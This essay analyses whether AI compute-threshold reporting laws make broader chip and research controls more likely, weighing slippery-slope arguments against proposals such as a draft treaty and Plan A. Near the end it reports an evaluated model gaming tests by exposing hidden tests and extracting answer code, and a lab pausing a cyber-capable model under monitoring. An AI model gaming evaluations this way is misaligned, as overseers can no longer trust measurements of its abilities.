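Togelius also rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes rare material and special centrifuges, and people get the civilian benefit through the electricity grid, not from reactors at home. A state can therefore control uranium without monitoring how people use electricity. But the same AI chip can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, and an inspector has to know something about the computation to tell which. This is a strong reason to expect general chip controls to be intrusive.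 It is a weaker argument against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a run that large needs tens of thousands of chips, which nobody keeps at home.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, published in July 2026, makes a similar complaint about surveillance. It objects directly to Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to let governments monitor nearly all AI computing. It argues that if most business and politics come to depend on AI, officials with access to every AI system could read almost anything. Plan A promises that companies will not store some users' queries, but the strict version of that promise covers the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, about one-millionth of the 100 billion allowed under a limit with no such protection.

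The critic makes a slippery slope argument by calling this privacy promise "completely detachable" and predicting that governments would drop it. A commenter on the *AI 2040* critique argued that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan that leaves power with the people who carry it out, and that those people would benefit from choosing the second plan. The *AI 2040* team replied that rival plans face the same danger, which is a fair point when choosing among them. But the commenter's reasoning applies only weakly to a reporting threshold, because an office that receives a few companies' safety reports has little power to keep.

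Opponents of modest thresholds often bring up such plans anyway, and Volokh explains why this can be sensible. Voters rarely have time to work out where a proposal will lead, so they may reasonably distrust even a mild one if its sponsors are known to want something harsher. He says a clear benefit can outweigh this presumption, and he warns that it encourages people to attack their opponents' motives. Scher and colleagues want a cap on AI, so their support for a reporting rule might worry someone who fears caps. Heim and Koessler recommend a threshold as a filter for closer testing, so the presumption gives much less reason to distrust them.

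### What a register makes cheaper

Gun registration could lead to confiscation in several ways. A register might make people see owning a gun as a privilege, or pass as too small a change to resist. It might give gun-control campaigners momentum, or discourage people from buying guns and so shrink the group of voters who oppose confiscation. Volokh finds none of these very plausible here. He gives more weight to the practical and legal help that a register gives the police. It helps them find guns, and although the American constitution forbids searching every house in a city for guns, a magistrate might accept an entry in a register as good reason to search one. England, New York City and Australia all confiscated guns after registering them, although Volokh admits that nobody can be sure the registers helped to cause this.

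He uses invented figures to show how a lower cost can change a vote without changing anyone's principles. A city is considering cameras on its street lamps. Of its voters, 20 per cent want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras whose tapes are soon wiped, and 60 per cent want cameras with permanent records and face recognition. But 30 per cent of those who favour some kind of camera would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for the full system therefore gets 42 per cent and fails, while a proposal for simple cameras gets 56 per cent and passes. Once the cameras are up, the expense no longer deters anyone. The full system then passes with 60 per cent, so the voters who wanted only simple cameras have helped to bring about a system they opposed.

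A duty to report large training runs could make licensing cheaper in the same way. A regulator would learn from the reports who trains the largest models, and its officials would learn how to judge a developer's safety tests. Volokh counts such experience as a saving. In his example, officials who run a small school voucher programme learn how to run a larger one. He adds that a bad experience with the small programme may turn voters against both.

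The comparison with guns fails because a gun register lists the guns that the police would later seize, while a register of training runs above 10^26 FLOP omits the smaller runs that a wider rule would reach. Such a register makes it easier to license the biggest developers but does very little to help anyone control home computers. Requiring chip sellers to record their customers would be closer to gun registration, and people who fear controls on hardware have more reason to resist that.

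If a reporting rule makes licensing easier to adopt, official cost estimates for a licensing bill should be lower where a reporting office already exists, and the bill's sponsors should mention that office's staff and records. This effect would look doubtful if places without a reporting rule adopted licensing just as readily, or if a legislature ignored the existing office and created a new one.

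Volokh also suggests that constitutional rights can make moderate regulation easier to accept. If courts firmly protected a limited right to own guns, some voters would stop fearing confiscation and might support registration. Togelius wants the law to treat the freedom to compute as part of freedom of speech. A right of that kind, limited to people's own devices, might reassure those who would accept a threshold for data centres if they didn't fear wider controls. But Togelius would extend the right to forbid any regulation of large models, including such a threshold.

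### Evasion and the demand for enforcement

Moderate voters can usually get the policy they want. If 30 per cent of a city wants no cameras, 40 per cent wants simple ones and 30 per cent wants the full system, the moderates can vote with the third group to install cameras and with the first to block the full system. They lose this power when enough other voters rank the moderate position last. Volokh calls such preferences "multi-peaked". The street-camera vote is an example, because some voters think that cameras are a waste of money but that a city which has paid for them should make full use of them.

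Evasion can have the same effect. Volokh imagines voters choosing whether to leave marijuana legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with strict enforcement. Some would prefer no ban, but think a law that everyone ignores is worse than one that the police enforce. He assumes that any change needs 55 per cent of the vote.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
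| 10% | Legal | Light ban | Strict ban |
| 20% | Legal | Strict ban | Light ban |
| 20% | Light ban | Legal | Strict ban |
| 10% | Light ban | Strict ban | Legal |
| 10% | Strict ban | Legal | Light ban |
| 30% | Strict ban | Light ban | Legal |

A strict ban on marijuana proposed at the start gets 50 per cent of the vote and fails. A light ban gets 60 per cent and passes. When people flout it, a move to a strict ban also gets 60 per cent, because 20 per cent of voters who never wanted a ban now want the police to enforce it. Legalising marijuana again would get only 50 per cent, so the strict ban stays.

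Volokh had missed this possibility himself when he wrote an article in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers might disguise themselves with hats and sunglasses, and that the public might then demand a law punishing the car's owner, whoever was driving. Volokh did not mind that outcome, but he recognised that other supporters of the cameras might. He suggested they ask for a clause forbidding owner liability. The clause would not bind a later legislature, but it might embarrass legislators who wanted to remove it.

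The same process could supply the premise that Togelius needs. If developers stay below a reporting threshold by dividing their work or moving it abroad, some legislators who never wanted the threshold might be annoyed enough by the evasion to vote for inspections or records of chip sales. If many legislators who voted against the original rule later support stricter enforcement and give evasion as their reason, Volokh's mechanism is at work. If all the support comes from people who backed the first rule, they may have wanted the stricter one from the beginning. And if legislators respond to widespread evasion by repealing or neglecting the threshold, evasion has not driven them towards wider controls.

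### How a law changes opinions

People also take the law as evidence of what is true or right. Volokh gives the example of someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, except that Congress has banned it. If he thinks Congress is right about 70 per cent of the time, he may reasonably conclude that peyote is probably dangerous. He may then be more willing to support another law based on that belief.

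A real debate about surveillance went much the same way. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that police don't need a warrant to record the telephone numbers a person dials. When Congress considered similar tracking of internet use after the September 11 attacks, people argued about whether websites were like telephone numbers, but few asked whether the 1979 decision had been right. They had also largely forgotten that the court relied partly on telephone customers knowing that the company records the numbers they dial. That reasoning applied much less well to the internet.

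Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where the subject is complicated, most people have no firm view, and the public trusts the lawmakers involved. AI fits the first two conditions well. Trust is less certain. Volokh thinks people learn little from a law they see as a favour to special interests, and Togelius already accuses AI companies of promoting fear so that regulation will remove their competitors. If that suspicion spread, a threshold would do less to change attitudes.

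A threshold might also get credit for results it did not cause. Volokh warns that when a good result follows a law, people tend to assume that the law produced it. AI catastrophes may be rare with or without regulation, so several years without one after a threshold takes effect would be little evidence that it worked. Supporters could still cite those years as a success and ask for a wider rule. Opponents could cite them as proof that the danger was imaginary, so it isn't clear whether the mistake would lead to wider or looser controls.

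Once a rule is familiar, a stricter one can also look moderate. In one experiment that Volokh describes, half the participants chose a mid-priced camera over a cheap one. When the researchers offered another group a more expensive camera as well, 72 per cent chose the mid-priced one. Similarly, once a reporting duty is in force and nobody discusses repealing it, licensing may look like a sensible compromise between reporting and a ban.

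Researchers could test this by repeatedly surveying people in California and in comparable states about licensing, before and after a threshold takes effect. If Volokh's theory is right, support will rise faster in California, mainly among people who had no strong opinion. If it rises equally everywhere, or only after a widely reported accident, the threshold is not the cause.

### Changes that nobody notices

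Some changes may pass because each is too small to be worth opposing. Volokh quotes Barbara Fass, the mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault weapons. She said that gun control had to come "a step at a time", and that by the time people noticed, it would have gone further than most Americans would have agreed to. This can happen because people are busy with other things, even if nobody changes their mind about guns and no law becomes cheaper to enforce.

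Regulators can widen a compute threshold less visibly by changing its definitions than by changing the number, since anyone can compare the new figure with the old. A regulator could keep the threshold at 10^26 FLOP but count more kinds of computation towards it, such as generating synthetic data. Few voters would notice, but companies would. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, publicly complained about how SB 1047 treated fine-tuned models and copies of models that the bill already covered. With so much money at stake, the AI industry is less likely to miss a small amendment than an ordinary gun owner is.

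A series of amendments would be evidence for this mechanism if each passed with little debate and together they brought in many more developers. If every proposed change to a definition draws letters from companies and press coverage, inattention can't explain much. If no slide occurred, that would not show the warnings were foolish. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by the economists Rizzo and Whitman, points out that a slippery slope argument may prevent the events it predicts if enough people believe it.

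### Who gains power

A law can also change which groups are strong enough to pass the next one. Volokh gives the example of a gun law that reduces the number of gun owners, which leaves fewer voters to oppose confiscation. An AI threshold seems unlikely to reduce the number of people who use AI, but it would create officials whose careers depend on the rule and auditors who earn fees from it. Both would gain if the rule covered more models, and companies that already comply might side with them.

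The exempt companies would have an interest in keeping the threshold from being lowered. A startup that doesn't object to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP may oppose one of 10^24 because it would be covered, and the lower the proposed threshold, the more companies are in that position. Opposition may therefore start small and grow with each attempt to lower the threshold. This is roughly the opposite of what happens with a gun register that gradually discourages ownership, since fewer gun owners are left to oppose further controls.

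Researchers can track this in lobbying records and legislative testimony. The objectors' case would be stronger if the regulator's own staff, paid auditors and covered companies became the main advocates of a lower threshold. It would be weaker if the agency asked for a higher threshold so that it could concentrate on fewer models, or if covered companies spent their money lobbying for repeal.

### Unequal treatment

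Once the law has granted something to one group, it can seem unfair to deny it to another. Volokh cites the Dutch courts on assisted suicide. They first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients die, then extended this to patients who were suffering unbearably but not dying, and then to patients whose suffering was mental. Eventually they included a 50-year-old woman whose two sons had died. The judges could have drawn a line at each stage, but the particular person in front of them seemed to be suffering as much as the last.

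Under a compute threshold, the complaint would come from a company that the law already covers. The company could point to a rival whose model is just as capable but took slightly less computation to train, and ask why the rival doesn't have to report. A regulator can respond by covering the rival or by exempting the company. Equal treatment alone does not favour either option, as Volokh's examples show. If a city bans picketing outside homes but exempts labour disputes, a court will probably strike down the whole ban rather than extend it to labour disputes.

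The AI Act makes it fairly easy to answer a complaint of unfairness by extending the duties to a rival's model, because the European Commission can already designate a model below the compute threshold. Such complaints will arise whether or not there is a slope, so the argument depends on how officials respond to them. The objectors have a point if officials usually extend the duties to the rival, but if officials usually grant exemptions, demands for equal treatment are weakening the rule.

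Officials also sometimes abandon a line because it is too hard to apply. Volokh describes how American courts stopped asking whether a religious practice was central to someone's faith, partly because they felt unfit to judge, and so came to protect much more unusual beliefs. Similarly, a regulator tired of disputes over whether a model gives "expert-level" help might replace a capability threshold with a rule covering every model that gives any help with biology. A compute threshold gives officials less reason to do this.

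### How a vague reason extends an exact rule

Rizzo and Whitman offer an explanation that fits most of these cases. People in law and politics have to justify what they do, so a slippery slope is usually a chain of arguments in which accepting one makes the next easier to accept. Their main example in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* is public healthcare. Once taxpayers fund everyone's treatment, they pay when someone eats badly or takes risks, which gives the state a reason to regulate diet or sex that would have had little force before. They point to California's 1992 motorcycle helmet law, which legislators supported partly because taxpayers were paying for many of the injuries. An AI threshold could work similarly if the public came to hold the state responsible for preventing AI catastrophes, because an accident with an exempt model would then look like the government's failure.

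Rizzo and Whitman distinguish four levels of argument. At the lowest, people argue about a decision, such as whether a certain model must be reported, and settle it by applying a rule, such as a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If they disagree about the rule, they appeal to a theory about what the rule is for. Theories in turn rest on a research program, Rizzo and Whitman's term for a broad set of assumptions about what counts as a good reason. An exact threshold ends most arguments about particular models, but Rizzo and Whitman warn that a slope blocked at one level often reappears at the next.

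Objectors' best reply to the claim that 10^26 is a bright line is that the reason for the line is vague. If the line is meant to prevent "catastrophic risk", anyone who can describe a smaller model as a catastrophic risk has an argument for lowering it, and the legislature has already accepted the premise. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* says that slippery slopes are more likely when the accepted theory is vague and when the people who decide disagree. For example, a legislator worried about biological weapons and one worried about cyberattacks may each add models that seem similar to those already covered, but judge similarity by different criteria, and end up with a list that neither would have chosen.

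A careful definition reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That excludes many complaints about AI, such as bias in hiring. But the risk need only be "foreseeable and material", which leaves much room to argue about how likely the harm has to be.

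The preambles and debates of later bills would show whether the reason given for the first threshold is leading legislators to widen the controls. Rizzo and Whitman's account fits if sponsors use the phrase "catastrophic risk" for harms that nobody mentioned when the first threshold passed, and treat the earlier law as having settled that the state must prevent them. It fits badly if each extension rests on new evidence about a particular class of models, such as tests showing that smaller models can now help make a weapon.

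## The case for thresholds, as a limit on regulation or as a first stage

Supporters of thresholds disagree about what should come after them. Some want a law that covers only the few largest models, and they see the threshold as what keeps it narrow. They can say that they dislike the broader controls objectors fear as much as the objectors do. Others believe that AI far beyond human ability could kill everyone, and they have published proposals for governments to go on to ban large training runs, track chips and restrict research, which is the kind of outcome the slippery slope argument warns about.

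### A filter that exempts most developers

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a filter for closer testing. A developer below the threshold would have no further duties under the rule. A regulator could require some precautions above the threshold based on compute alone, but Heim and Koessler think the regulator should be able to drop any that prove unnecessary. They add that most requirements in a full set of AI laws should not depend on compute at all.

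The aim of finding the models worth testing can justify raising a threshold as easily as lowering it. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it. But if experience shows that the models above the threshold pose little risk, the regulator should raise it. Cheaper computing is another reason to raise it, because the rule starts to burden smaller developers it was meant to spare. Rizzo and Whitman warned that an exact rule can be extended when the reason for it is vague, but finding the models worth testing is a narrower reason than preventing catastrophic risk.

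Tests will probably sometimes turn up alarming results that lead to more rules, and an objector may call this a slippery slope. But a rule that follows from evidence about the models it covers is hard to call a slide, since the legislature has learned something new. The objector's worry is more serious if regulators treat every unclear result as a danger and never lift a precaution. One could check this by counting how often regulators exempt a model after testing it.

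Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP. The European and Californian thresholds are both higher, so each would have covered fewer models.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, has also defended thresholds as a way to reduce burdens. If a legislature deleted only the words "above 10^26 FLOP" from a duty to test models, the duty would also apply to a student who trains a small model for a course. An opponent who removes the threshold but not the duty therefore widens the law. This defence depends on what the legislature would otherwise do, because a threshold reduces no one's burden if the alternative is no AI law at all.

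A legislature can also make a threshold harder to lower by fixing it in statute. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, only new legislation could change the $100 million cost floor in the vetoed SB 1047. The state office that worried Andreessen Horowitz could have lowered the compute figure, but models that cost less than the floor would have stayed exempt until legislators changed it. Such a floor prevents an agency from gradually extending the rules to cheaper models, but it does much less to restrain the legislature, which can amend its own law.

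### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

People who defend much wider controls also claim that ordinary citizens would hardly notice them. After the release of Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China monitor nearly all AI computing, several critics said it would create an "Orwellian dystopia". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the plan, replied in July 2026 with the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If he is right about Plan A, a duty to report a few large training runs should worry people far less.

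Under the rules he describes, chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. A buyer would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they said they were. The chips would eventually carry software that let either government halt them.

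Alexander compares this with American rules on Xanax and Adderall, two potentially addictive medicines. The factories that make them and the pharmacies that sell them register and accept inspections. Doctors and patients find the system maddening, and shortages sometimes occur, but a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. He expects chip rules to be easier to enforce, because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. He guesses they might raise chip prices by a few per cent. The price of a given amount of chip computing falls by about 30 per cent a year, which would offset a 5 per cent rise in about seven weeks.

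He concludes that the rules would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying regulation makes them to work in. These figures are rough. In a footnote, he gives his own estimate as a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile. A chip expert he consulted estimated from the 20th to the 95th, and Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable gave from the 60th to the 97th. The ranking also measures the burden on people in the chip industry, while the critics are worried about harm to everyone else.

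### Xanax or cocaine

Alexander recognises that enforcing a rule can do more damage than the rule itself. His example is the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug-sniffing dogs at airports, and to Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries. American drug control therefore includes both the paperwork he finds harmless and the powers his critics fear. To reassure them, he needs a reason to think that chip rules would work like the rules on Xanax rather than the ban on cocaine.

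The small number of chip factories gives supporters of thresholds a fairly good answer to the comparison with drug enforcement. Inspectors can enforce most of the rules at factories and data centres, without searching people in the street. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide than drugs in a dealer's pocket.

The comparison is weaker where a rule leaves people no lawful way to get what they want. A patient with a prescription can buy Xanax, and a developer who has reported a training run can go ahead with it, but a developer can't lawfully train a model that exceeds a cap. If that model would be worth billions of dollars, developers would be strongly tempted to evade the cap, and officials would have more reason to ask for informants and searches. Alexander wrote the comparison to defend Plan A, which includes such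 a cap, a ceiling on what AI systems may be able to do. The comparison is therefore a better defence of a reporting threshold than of Plan A.

Even the Xanax rules affect individuals, because pharmacies have to record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. This is a compulsory record of what private people take, though patients may find it tolerable.

Alexander also compares the drug rules as they stand today, without tracing the order in which they were adopted. The comparison therefore can't show whether the milder rules made the harsher ones easier to adopt, which is the concern behind a slippery slope argument. Fear of addiction might have produced both without either making the other easier to adopt.

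### Controls that arrived by another route

Alexander also argues that people already live with more surveillance than Plan A would add. In January 2026, he writes, the Trump administration adopted rules requiring AI chipmakers to check their customers' identities as banks do, to certify the physical security of their customers' own customers, and to have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance. The rules were part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. As far as he knows, none of the people who call Plan A a threat to freedom had commented on them.

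These rules are a step towards hardware controls, but a compute threshold did not cause them, so they fit the slippery slope argument poorly. President Trump had revoked the federal reporting threshold a year earlier, and his administration then regulated chip sales for trade and security reasons. But if Alexander is right that hardly anyone noticed the rules, they also help the objector by supporting Volokh's point that controls can grow because people are busy with other things.

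In the same essay, Alexander concedes three drawbacks of Plan A: an extra burden on the chip industry, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware, and a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also admits, as the plan's critics fear, that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it. This is a slippery slope argument from a supporter of the plan, and he offers no remedy for it.

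Alexander asks critics to name the particular harms they expect instead of talking about a surveillance state, which is much the same as what Schauer's test requires. But his own advice for the period before governments are ready for Plan A gives critics something particular to quote. He writes that supporters should spread the idea and take "low-risk, reversible steps" that leave them ready for "decisive moves" in the future. Critics will notice the phrase "decisive moves". Alexander would reply that the early steps are "reversible", and a reporting duty does fit that description because a legislature can repeal it.

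### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 describes the danger case in more detail than most objectors have. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which may take decades. They concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and creating some risk of authoritarian rule.

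Developers could carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government concerned would report it in advance and give the treaty's technical body access to all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The treaty would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP, as well as more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that existed before the treaty took effect.

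The chip limit is meant to fit these numbers. It is 16 H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On optimistic assumptions, that many chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored owner could do small training runs, but a forbidden one would be impractical. The limit applies to any set of chips that are in one place or work together. A person could own more in separate places, as long as nobody linked them or moved them to avoid monitoring.

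Under the treaty, governments would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites in ways that would escape monitoring, and on designing better AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as either monitored or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research, but they argue that without restrictions, better methods would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable.

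The head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the chip limit and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. Scher and colleagues already suggest that the chip limit might have to fall to eight. An objector can therefore point to a slippery slope within the treaty itself, since one official could tighten the limits further. The technical body could also allow exceptions above the cap, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

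Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that superintelligence would be worse, because on the present path perhaps one to ten people would control it. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. The first argument is strong for people who expect superintelligence soon but weak for others. The government examples show that such powers are familiar, but an objector may take them as a warning about how readily people get used to such powers.

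### A notice before a ban

Scher and colleagues know that no government will sign their treaty today. In an appendix they set out how the world might get there.

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI. They start tracking chips and research, and publish a limited amount of what they find.
2. Each year they confidentially tell each other about their most consequential AI systems. They also give notice of major training runs above agreed thresholds.
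3. They negotiate the ban on large training runs, the chip controls and the research restrictions, and test ways of checking compliance.
4. They put the treaty into effect.

Two later stages deal with preparing for superintelligence and then building it safely. A notification threshold comes at step 2 and a ban follows, the order that slippery slope objectors predict. The appendix describes this sequence as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", and an objector who quotes the sequence should quote that description too. But the disclaimer doesn't remove the difficulty, since Scher and colleagues explain in the main text that they included the stages because governments might accept "measures that build toward" the treaty before they accept the treaty itself. Their separate list of things governments could do now includes tracking chips and having AI companies privately share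 information with officials.

Other supporters of thresholds are just as open about wanting further restrictions. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the complaint that the book would limit how many AI chips a person may own with "Yes. We also advocate a research ban." The page suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s, arguing that a limit set too low would hamper a few people, while one set too high would kill everyone. That reasoning would support almost any reduction in the limit, as long as some danger remained.

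Anthony Aguirre, who defended the compute figure to ABC News, also supports controls that go well beyond reporting requirements. His essay Keep the Future Human describes chips that work only in approved locations, connect only to approved chips and switch off when they have used up a licensed amount of computation. A person can sincerely defend a threshold as a filter and still want much stricter controls later.

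### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, released *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its Plan A would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Alexander's summary, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of the existing chips. The chips would then go to data centres that both countries can audit.

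Unlike the treaty, Plan A allows AI to keep improving while the agreement is in force. The two governments set a ceiling on what AI systems can do and raise it together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans. They hurry partly because they expect any agreement to break down eventually. A rising ceiling is nearly the opposite of the slippery slope feared by people who worry about an ever-tighter limit on AI capability. Plan A instead tightens the rules on who may hold chips and publish models.

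| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No runs above 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors must approve those above 10^22 | Allowed in audited data centres, under a ceiling that rises in stages |
| AI chips | Sets above 16 H100-equivalents go to monitored sites | New and existing chips go to audited data centres |
| Home computers | No limits on ordinary machines | Limits on production or a redesign of the chips, if output grows enough |
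| Open-weight models | People may keep existing ones, but may not train them further by more than 10^23 FLOP | Companies may not train new ones after 2030 |
| Research | Bans some work on more capable or efficient AI | Slows some work, and requires companies to publish their methods |

Plan A comes closer than the treaty to regulating home computers, which is what objectors worry about. Its forecasters calculate that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If production of these devices grew enough, however, a group might be able to gather that much hardware unnoticed. So if output seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments would limit it with tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or do both. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s. Alexander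 stresses that people would keep the machines they own and would not need a licence for new ones, though they might pay a tax. Output may never approach that level, but the plan shows that serious people have thought about regulating ordinary hardware and that objectors are not inventing the idea.

Plan A would ban new open-weight models because a company can't withdraw them or add safeguards once people have downloaded them, as it can with models it runs on its own machines. Existing open models would remain legal, and nobody would search computers for them. The plan would also make developers publish their research, so that others with enough chips could build comparable systems and a few companies wouldn't control AI. Its forecasters expect about ten companies, in three to six countries, to have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. Alexander is less hopeful, but he suspects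 that by 2030 leading models may cost too much for anyone to give them away.

Supporters of Plan A may later ask for more. In an online discussion on GreaterWrong, a reader urged the AI Futures Project to stop researchers from sharing discoveries. Someone who appears to be one of the plan's creators replied that such restrictions have real downsides, but that he was open to them "if the political will for it manifests" and if the group could find ways to reduce the harm. He also called Plan S, a proposal for a much longer delay, a serious option that might be better than Plan A. The follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A* invites work on plans that are less desirable than Plan A but easier to carry out. An objector could read that as a search for a first step, though it may equally be a willingness to settle for less.

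### Advocates' intentions as evidence

These documents show that some people do want such controls, so it is wrong to tell an objector that nobody does. Support for strict controls also extends beyond a few writers. According to Scher and colleagues, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The signatories were asking for more than a reporting requirement, though they did not necessarily accept a limit of 16 chips.

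The documents are much weaker evidence of what legislators intend. Volokh's example of someone who wanted gun control "a step at a time" was a mayor, whereas Scher and colleagues work at a research institute and write that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Alexander expects Plan A to stay outside respectable politics until 2028 or 2029. A senator who votes for a reporting rule may have read neither document, or may have read both and prefer the rule because it is milder. Stronger evidence would be a sponsor who describes the rule as preparation for a cap, or a bill that borrows the treaty's definitions.

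Even proof that some legislators wanted a cap would not show that a reporting law makes one more likely, though determined advocates could increase any effect the law does have. Suppose an objector puts the chance of an eventual cap at 3 per cent with a reporting law and 2 per cent without one. He then reads the treaty, learns that a cap has more support than he thought, and raises his estimates to 6 and 5 per cent. He is right to worry more about caps, but the reporting law still adds only one percentage point. If the law makes advocates more effective, the new figures might instead be 6 and 4 per cent, and the law would add two points.

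The advocates' accounts of how they might succeed only partly support the objection. In the treaty's appendix, governments build trust through notices and disclosures before they agree to a ban, so early reporting does help lead to one. But those arrangements are between the United States and China, and they don't include a California law requiring published safety reports. In Plan A, a series of frightening advances in AI moves the American government to act. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when people take up whatever plan is ready. If that is right, a reporting law matters less than the next disaster, and blocking the law would do little to prevent a cap.

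A threshold meant as a filter could still help people who want a cap, because both require someone to count training compute and check the count. But the overlap is limited. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, while the treaty's count also includes later rounds of training. The treaty also requires a register of every large set of chips, with locations and, where available, serial numbers, which governments would update at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give two weeks' notice. SB 53's reports on safety practices and incidents contain almost none of this information. Someone who fears a cap would therefore have a much better reason to object to a bill that requires companies to report the serial numbers of chips than to one that requires them to report the results of safety tests.

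## Whether a threshold can be held in place

People who want stricter controls could get them by persuading someone to move an existing threshold, or by persuading whoever applies it to read it more broadly. How easy this would be depends on how much judgement applying the threshold requires and on who has the legal power to revise it. Compute and capability thresholds both have what Walton calls a grey zone, but in different places.

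### An exact number and a judged ability

The choice of number for a compute threshold is a grey zone, but even a conventional figure can be fairly stable if enough people adopt it. President Biden's executive order, the vetoed SB 1047 and SB 53 all used 10^26 FLOP. SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, also requires the state officials who review its definitions to consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. A legislature that lowered its number on its own would have to explain why it differed from the others. But if Congress adopted a lower number, California would have a reason to follow.

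A capability threshold leaves more to judgement. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. Those properties are also likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. If finding one brings new legal duties, developers have a reason to avoid testing for them.

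### Three scores for the same model

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it used its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

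| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons this long |

Suppose a law required a licence for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. The choice of method would also affect how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. Officials could therefore bring a company under the law by changing a scoring rule rather than the number in the statute. They could reasonably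 defend the change, because someone who wants to know how well a model does its assigned work should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about hacking may think that breaking into the test is the ability that matters.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities, that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own set of capability thresholds. This was a restrained judgement, since METR could have treated 270 hours as a reason for alarm. It also depended partly on information from OpenAI, which had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public material. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.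 If a licence had depended on the result, both sides would have had ample grounds to dispute it.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI had a harder case that August with GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Reasonable testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one has to be.

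OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra met the threshold. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that Astra "may meet" it. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

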